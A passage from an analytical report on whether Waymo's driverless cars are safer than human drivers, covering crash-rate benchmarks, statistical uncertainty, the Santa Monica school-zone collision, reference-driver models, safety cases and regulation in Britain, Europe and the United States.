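The city intervals treat the human rates as exact, and the last interval comes from Teoh and colleagues. The mix of cities hardly distorted the total, even though Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles supplied a large share of the human miles. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at their local crash rates, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 67% fewer.

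Two crashes are too few to prove much, as Waymo's early record in Austin shows. It had two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. Eighteen months later, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin. By its own comparison, it had about 11 injury crashes there where human drivers would have had 68, a reduction of 84% with an interval from 71% to 92%. This later figure is far more informative, but it doesn't correct the earlier one because it covers a different kind of crash and uses a different benchmark.

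### What can be said of deaths alone

The American death rate counts people killed, whereas both comparisons count vehicles involved in crashes. In Waymo's example of the difference between counting crashes and counting vehicles, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Since American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, comparing a fleet's rate of crash involvement with the national number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

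In the four areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. Waymo had none on record in its first 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.1 in that distance, and the chance of having none would be about one in three. Waymo's record is therefore almost no evidence that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

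At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo still had none, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, since average drivers would manage that only about once in 400 times. Two would be weak evidence, because average drivers would have two or fewer 6% of the time. Waymo doesn't publish the number of fatal crashes separately. It counts them among serious crashes, so there were at most three if the count is complete, and it says it hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

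Waymo also points to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because such a test contains only crashes that people have had, it can't reveal a kind of crash that people rarely cause, such as driving on with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

### Who runs into whom

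In both comparisons, driverless cars were best at avoiding crashes at intersections. In Waymo's data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and this difference accounts for almost half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes showed the smallest reduction, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

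Teoh and colleagues count 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo car and two in which the Waymo car rear-ended someone else. Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so that difference may be chance. They found no reduction in crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, and at the human rate it would have had 2.5. These numbers are too small to contradict the 86% reduction in cyclist injuries that Waymo reports over five times the distance.

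*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint from November, compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes, which requires no mileage data. This comparison covers every company that files with NHTSA, but it can't show who crashes more often. A type of crash can make up a small share of driverless cars' crashes because the cars avoid it or because they have many crashes of other kinds.

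A language model sorted the written crash descriptions into types, and Jang then repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash. Two differences survived every version:

- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in a left turn through oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.
- Crashes involving a single vehicle made up 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

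The finding about turns is less secure, because the federal files have no field against which to check how well the model recognised them.

For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of times the driverless car hit another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle hit it. In human traffic this ratio is 1, because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

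A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Jang checked whether they were stationary at impact more often than human-driven cars and found that they were stationary less often, in 52% of cases compared with 65%. This result and the lower rate of being hit per mile in the IIHS study suggest that the ratio is low mostly because driverless cars rarely hit the car in front. Hard braking could still cause some of the remaining crashes.

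### Traps in the federal crash files

Jang also gives several warnings to people who use these files. The first is that companies record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and may present them as the record of the whole industry.

Tows are also an unreliable sign of a severe crash, because companies send a truck whenever a driverless car can't resume driving by itself, even if a knocked sensor is the only damage. Only the driverless car needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in 159. If an analyst counts every tow as a sign of a severe crash, severe backing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times the human share. If the analyst counts only tows of the other vehicle, no severe backing crashes remain.

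The companies write the crash descriptions, and their wording also affects how readers interpret the crashes. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the language model recognised only seven of these from the text, despite instructions to ignore fault. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. The wording may influence human readers too, and the IIHS team worked from the same descriptions, some of which were partly blacked out.

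### Choosing the human drivers to compare with

The two comparisons use different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police, which it puts at 32% of injury crashes, and this multiplies its rate by about 1.5. Differences in geography probably explain most of the remaining gap. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crashes are more common in dense districts.

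Waymo's benchmark fits its routes better but takes more modelling. The IIHS benchmark is simpler and probably makes the comparison too hard on Waymo in San Francisco. Even so, Waymo's injury rate there is 0.67, about half the IIHS benchmark of 1.27. Waymo's rate in the city is therefore lower than either benchmark, though the 90% reduction it reports depends heavily on its adjustments.

The IIHS benchmark has problems too. Official figures for human mileage in the San Francisco area jumped by 29% in 2024, perhaps because of an error, and higher mileage lowers the human crash rate. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes with damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so human drivers in Phoenix look somewhat worse. Teoh and colleagues found that the odd mileage figures made no real difference to their conclusions, but they did not adjust the Phoenix rate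 for Arizona's lower threshold.

Neither comparison includes freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited, so the record provides little evidence about the kind of driving that California stopped in November 2026. On ordinary streets, nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for a quarter of the human crashes. Some of the difference in injuries may therefore come from slower roads. Neither comparison adjusts for the higher risk at night, which puts Waymo at a disadvantage because about 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

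Average human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing robotaxis with them shows what happens if robotaxis replace the present mix of drivers, not how robotaxis compare with a careful driver. Insurance data allow a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, in which the cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of people in recent cars, which have better safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the difference. However, two injury claims are a small sample, and nobody has mileage for sober and attentive drivers alone.

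### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. About 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones.

Jang estimates how much of the difference in injury rates arises because some driverless cars are empty. Among the more severe crashes of driverless cars, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This estimate does not account for the possibility that occupied cars drive at different times and speeds from empty ones.

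Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by 82%, the same drop as for injury crashes. This is a good argument that the reduction is mostly real. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, which don't depend on who is in the robotaxi, also fell sharply.

By a rough calculation, the doubts about reporting and empty cars could lower the headline figure to 59%. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. If Waymo's 183 crashes also rose to 285, in the proportion that Jang found between occupied cars and all cars, the reduction would fall to 59%. Only a much larger error would remove the difference, and both changes are probably too harsh already, because people do leave injuries unreported and Jang's figures come from other years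 and several companies.

Robotaxis can also add traffic by driving without passengers. At Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Software releases and new cities

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. Most of the miles are recent, so the total mainly reflects recent software. But it is still an average over many releases, and a single release can suddenly change how a car behaves. The August 2025 release, for example, led cars to pass stopped school buses.

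Suppose a release stays in use for four weeks, or 16 million miles. If it has no serious crashes in that time, the rule of three puts its serious-crash rate below 0.19 per million miles, just under the human rate of 0.21. That would barely show that the release was safer than average drivers, and a single serious crash would leave the question open. The long record can support trust in how the company develops and checks its software, but it can't show that the next version is safe.

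A new city raises the same difficulty. In his paper on insurance, Jang calculates Waymo's rate of reportable crashes per million miles between June 2025 and April 2026 as 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. These rates include minor contact and aren't comparable with rates for human drivers. Jang also estimated the miles in each city from its share of Waymo's lifetime total. That method gives Austin 7.3 million miles for the eleven months, but Waymo's totals suggest that its cars drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone, so Austin's true rate was probably a good deal lower.

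Jang then used data from the four cities to predict the crash rate in three others before the cars had driven there, weighting each known city by how closely it resembled the new one in street layout, population and past crashes. For Denver, the 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. For Miami, it ran from 0.045 to 11.3, so the upper end was about 250 times the lower. The middle estimates for the three cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, are hard to believe because they are all well below the lowest rate among the four known cities. The width of the intervals is more useful, because it shows how uncertain a prediction for a new city is when it is based on only four others.

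### Who produced the evidence

Waymo supplies the crash reports and the mileage, and its staff designed the benchmark. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. NHTSA can investigate missing reports. An outsider can therefore check most of the calculation, but has to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

The IIHS study is independent of Waymo in its funding, its benchmark and its judgement of each crash, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. Two of its three authors also helped write guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. None of this suggests that the result is wrong, but the agreement between the two comparisons would be more convincing if someone other than Waymo had recorded the mileage.

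### Misconduct without a crash

The crash count leaves out errors that don't cause a collision, such as when a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus, enters a closed freeway lane, or cuts in front of a pedestrian who jumps back in time. The 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut would be counted only where someone ran into a car. According to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, a Waymo car held up an ambulance for about two minutes during the mass shooting in Austin, and such delays rarely appear in the federal data.

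Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes do the same. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the robotaxi may have contributed to the injury, but the crash isn't counted against it, just as it wouldn't be counted against a person who had stopped there. This would matter little if robotaxis and people stopped in awkward places equally often.

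A count also gives every injury crash the same weight. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, a case the NTSB is investigating. That crash counts the same as one in which another driver bumps into a waiting robotaxi and complains of a sore neck. To judge how well the cars follow rules and conventions, regulators would need other measures, such as violations per encounter with a school bus or minutes of blocked road per million miles.

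### What other operators publish

Waymo is the only company in the United States that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The others have to report their crashes but not how far they drive, so outsiders can't calculate how often they crash.

A crash count means little without the number of miles driven, since ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles and a good one over ten million. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the IIHS standard, compared with Waymo's 64, but Teoh and colleagues could not turn the 41 into a rate. They judged the Cruise car the likely or possible main cause in 22% of its crashes and the Waymo car in 16%, but with so few cases the difference doesn't mean much. Zoox had ten crashes that met the standard through 2024, none of them recorded as driverless.

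Tesla's driverless service began after the period the IIHS study covers. The number of cars Tesla has registered in Texas doesn't show how far they have driven. Waymo's results don't show how safe Tesla's cars are, because the two companies use different sensors and software. Without a figure for driverless miles, readers can't tell whether a Tesla fleet with few reported crashes is safe or has driven very little.

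In China, Baidu's published distance doesn't separate driverless kilometres from the rest, and NHTSA's crash reporting order applies only to American roads. To repeat the IIHS comparison for a Chinese city, an outside researcher would need the driverless distance and the number of crashes, both counted in a way that matches local police records.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to separate miles with a person in control from those without. They also ask for one record per crash and for limits on what companies may black out. Their study required three people to read hundreds of descriptions, a method Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

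## Who decides what is safe enough

A crash record shows how much harm a fleet has done, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable and whether a low total is enough. Regulators and developers use four standards for driverless cars:

- The fleet causes less harm than average human drivers would over the same distance, which engineers call a positive risk balance.
- In each situation, the car does at least as well as a careful and competent driver would.
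- The car obeys traffic law.
- The developer has an acceptable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

A fleet can pass the test of average harm and still drive worse than a careful person in one kind of place. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 95 on ordinary streets and five outside schools. Driverless cars replace them and injure 20, ten on ordinary streets and ten outside schools. Injuries fall by 80% overall but double outside schools. The 80 fewer injuries a year are a real benefit, but the total doesn't show that some of the remaining risk has moved to children.

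Traffic law doesn't settle what is safe enough, because a speed limit is the same whether a street is empty or full of children. A careful driver may also break the law, for example by crossing a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck that isn't going to move.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 miles per hour, past five cars facing the other way in a queue at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth car, went round its front and hurried across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

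Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6. If both drivers braked at 8 metres per second squared, the difference in impact speed would mean that the human started braking about a quarter of a second later.

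The approach speed mattered too. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. Before the impact, the square of the Waymo car's speed fell by

17² − 6² = 253.

A car that braked equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed up to √253, or about 16 miles per hour. For the modelled human, the same calculation gives √(17² − 14²), or just under 10 miles per hour. Both limits are probably a little low, because a slower car covers less road before it starts braking. The figures are rough and don't account for the girl having moved by the time a slower car arrived, but they suggest that approaching at 15 miles per hour instead of 17 might have prevented the collision.

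The speed limit directly beside the school is 15 miles per hour. That zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside the slower zone, so the car may have broken the limit slightly or sped up only after leaving the zone.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's handling of school buses, argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he says a child stepping out from between cars at drop-off time is not unusual. He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Mary Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, wants Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she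 emerged.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby. It will also cover speed limits and what the car did after the impact. A Reuters report in Claims Journal mentioned this investigation on 9 November but gave no outcome. The NTSB is investigating separately and has not announced a probable cause.

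### What a reference driver measures

Waymo's figure of 14 miles per hour comes from a reference-driver model, a program that simulates how a person would respond in the car's place. Waymo doesn't name the model in its statement, but Koopman thinks it is similar to NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict").

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe NIEON as an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population". Its response time depends on how the danger develops, and the researchers fit it to recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. A second part of the model then brakes and steers.

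Waymo tested its software and the NIEON model on the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler. In 16 of them, another road user did something unexpected and the simulated Waymo car had to take evasive action. Waymo's software prevented 12 of these collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented ten and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, but Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury more than NIEON in every case.

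NIEON's modelled human starts with the Waymo car's existing driving, including its speed, because Scanlon and colleagues wanted to measure evasive action alone. If the Waymo car had passed the school at 25 miles per hour, the modelled human would have too, and Waymo could still have reported that its car braked sooner. Even when such a comparison shows that the car reacted faster than a person, it can't show that a careful person would have been driving at 17 miles per hour.

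Waymo introduced a newer model in June 2026. Waymo (2026) says that this model, called ReD for "reference driver", can also represent how a competent driver anticipates danger and avoids it early. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain the method:

1. The simulated driver estimates where another vehicle is and how fast it is moving from how large it looks and how quickly it seems to grow.
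2. It imagines many paths the vehicle could take, giving more weight to those that follow the norms of the road.
3. It compares the likely outcomes with what it wants, such as making progress without a collision, and adds up the mismatch as "surprise".
4. When the surprise passes a threshold, it looks for a new plan.

The second step gives conventions a formal role. The simulated driver assumes an oncoming car will stay in its lane until the car starts to drift out. Without this assumption, it would brake for every oncoming car. But a careful driver outside a school trusts the norms less than usual and expects children to run out even when none has moved yet. The outcome of a test in Santa Monica would therefore depend on how much the engineers made the simulated driver trust others to follow the norms.

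Schumann and colleagues compared the ReD model with human behaviour in three situations: a car in front braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to yield at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two situations, and it also reproduced human behaviour in the third. None of these situations involved a pedestrian, so the comparison does not show how well ReD represents a careful driver near children.

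### Two official drivers who disagree

Reference drivers already appear in regulation. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It offers two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on what is preventable.

In the first model, the driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its own lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the second model, the driver brakes gently as soon as a risk begins to develop, and harder as the risk grows.

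*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which an American driver had braked in time for a car cutting in. The first model usually braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The second usually braked much earlier, perhaps because small sideways movements triggered it too easily. Regulators who use the first model may therefore excuse crashes that ordinary attentive drivers avoid, while those who use the second may demand more caution than people show. The sample leaves out drivers who steered away, distracted drivers and slow traffic, but the results still show that "competent and careful" does not yet describe one agreed way of driving.

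### Inside a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Santa Monica without a driver". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test, and explains why the smaller claims together support the main one.

One of those smaller claims might be that the car drives carefully enough near schools at drop-off time. To support it, the developer would need evidence that the car has accurate data on where schools are and when they open, slows down when children or queues of parents' cars are present, and can stop for a child who appears from behind a vehicle. Map audits, simulations and track tests with dummies could contribute. A reviewer would then look for gaps. For example, if the car slows only inside the official 15-mile-per-hour zone, the argument doesn't cover a queue of cars that stretches beyond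 the zone.

Two standards give developers more detailed instructions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, as when a working camera cannot see behind a parked van. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazards acceptably rare or mild, search for unknown ones, and give evidence that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low.

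UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, calls for a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics that the developer must cover or explain leaving out. For learned components, these include whether the training data represent the conditions of use and whether the tests are independent of the training. The developer also has to monitor the cars in service for signs that an assumption was wrong. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles, and US federal law doesn't require companies to follow it.

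Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open domain rather than from machine learning, since a hand-written program would also meet situations its developers had not foreseen. They accept that learned components add problems, because engineers can't inspect millions of weights as they would a design drawing, and a small change in the input may greatly change the output. A further standard, ISO/PAS 8800, covers these components, but it assumes the developer has already worked out what the whole car must do. It gives no method for turning, say, a 99.9% pedestrian detection rate into a probability of hitting a child.

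Nolte and colleagues also say that developers can reduce the remaining risk but never remove it, and that in severe cases a company must be prepared to take its fleet off the road. Society has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case makes that judgement easier to examine, but a company that chooses its own threshold and keeps its argument secret is still deciding for itself whether its vehicles are safe enough.

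### Approval in Britain and Europe

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for authorising vehicles. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with them than without. The fleet in the earlier example would probably meet the second aim. Whether it met the first would depend on whether officials compared it with human drivers street by street or only in total, and the wording of that aim allows either.

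The UK government published ten draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, they cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptation to road conditions. Because the principles emphasise behaviour, including anticipation, a low injury rate alone should not be enough. Officials will also use them to assess the fleet each year after authorisation. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the government saw no need for a separate principle on explainability.

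The United Nations uses the same comparison in a broader regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification of the guidance, which would treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept rather than a particular model. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, taking national differences into account, and no method would be preferred. This would avoid the problem with the two official drivers in Regulation 157, but it would give manufacturers more say in the standard they have to beat.

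A 2022 EU regulation sets the safety target as an accident rate per hour, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The regulation's indicative figure is one death per ten million hours of operation, roughly a third of the American rate of fatal crashes. As with the crash record, a company would need an enormous amount of driving to show directly that it meets this target.

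### Correction afterwards in the United States

US federal law has no comparable driving test. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA therefore acts mostly after something has gone wrong. In the Santa Monica case, for example, Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the collision and filed the required crash report on 28 January, and the agency opened its investigation the day it was filed. The NTSB investigates in more depth, but Koopman points out that its recommendations are not binding and that it has rated several of NHTSA's responses to earlier recommendations unacceptable.

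California requires permits for driverless cars, and since July 2026 its police have also been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Previously, police could stop a driverless car but had no driver to cite. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the department does with it, but it does create an official record of violations that don't cause a crash.

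Koopman goes further, suggesting a points system like the one for human drivers. Repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating, either entirely or in certain places. He also proposes federal tests of how cars behave at school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. These tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road, though they couldn't prove that a car is safe.

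Insurers make a separate judgement. According to Axios, the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and halved its rates for driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a person has to supervise. These rates depend on expected claims, so a car with low average claims can get a low rate even if it drives badly near schools.

### What error rate will people accept?

People generally want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a survey published in 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept both, the self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. About half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict who would ride in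 a robotaxi, and most people have little sense of the difference between one death in a million and one in ten million.

The British government commissioned a more detailed study, *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (Department for Transport, 2026). Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard. They accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it meant better than average. Many still found the phrase vague, and one said there were "15 different opinions about what it means".

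Participants mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom mentioned casualty rates. Some drivers wanted to add "considerate" to the standard, such as by letting people out at junctions. When discussing crashes, participants often assumed that a careful driver would have avoided them, a standard no real driver could meet.

A non-driver in Leicester was among the exceptions, arguing that machines deserve the leniency people get, since nobody would ban all human drivers after one accident. The sample was too small and selective to represent the country, but the responses suggest why Waymo's comparison of impact speeds persuaded few critics. The participants would probably have asked why the car was going that fast beside a school. They also distrusted information directly from manufacturers and put the most trust in independent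 audits and real-world safety data.

### Does a lower average excuse a bad error?

The case for rapid deployment starts with the nearly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. If driverless cars had half the human death rate and did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 2,000 of those deaths a year, so each year of delay in reaching that point would mean about 2,000 more deaths. A reader of Koopman's newsletter asks whether it is worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if far fewer people die overall, and notes that nearly all human drivers commit violations every day.

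This argument depends on a reduction in deaths that Waymo's record can't yet establish, though the evidence for a reduction in injuries is much stronger. It also depends on the service growing. Human drivers would cause about two deaths a year over the 4 million miles a week that Waymo now drives, so pausing the present service for a few months would directly lead to very few extra deaths. A pause would do more harm by slowing the service's growth, but that harm is harder to estimate.

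Koopman accepts that fewer injuries would be good, but he argues that a favourable average doesn't excuse negligent driving in a particular case, just as a surgeon's low death rate wouldn't excuse operating while drunk. He thinks the public will judge the cars crash by crash, and that the first death clearly caused by a Waymo car could threaten the company and perhaps the whole industry. If he is right, a company that wants to save lives in the long run also has a practical reason to be careful now.

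Shifting risk also raises a question of fairness. In the city example, the five additional people injured outside schools did not agree to accept that risk so that others could be safer. Supporters of deployment can reply that the present arrangement isn't fair either, since pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers. There was a similar division in Santa Monica, where critics called for Waymo's suspension after the collision while some local advocates sided with the company, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

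A service can usually be restricted at certain times or places instead of being stopped altogether. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's school district, after documenting 23 illegal passes of its buses, again asked Waymo to stop driving in the mornings and afternoons of school days. A pause of two hours each morning and two each afternoon would cover 20 of the 168 hours in a week. If the cars prevent injuries evenly through the week, the pause would give up about 12% of the benefit during term time, and less if it covered only streets with bus stops. The cars' average safety record is a good argument against shutting down the whole service, but it is little help in deciding whether they should be near school buses before the fault is fixed. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software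 to keep the cars away from buses, as Koopman suggests. In Austin, the company made that decision itself, over the objections of the district whose pupils were at risk.
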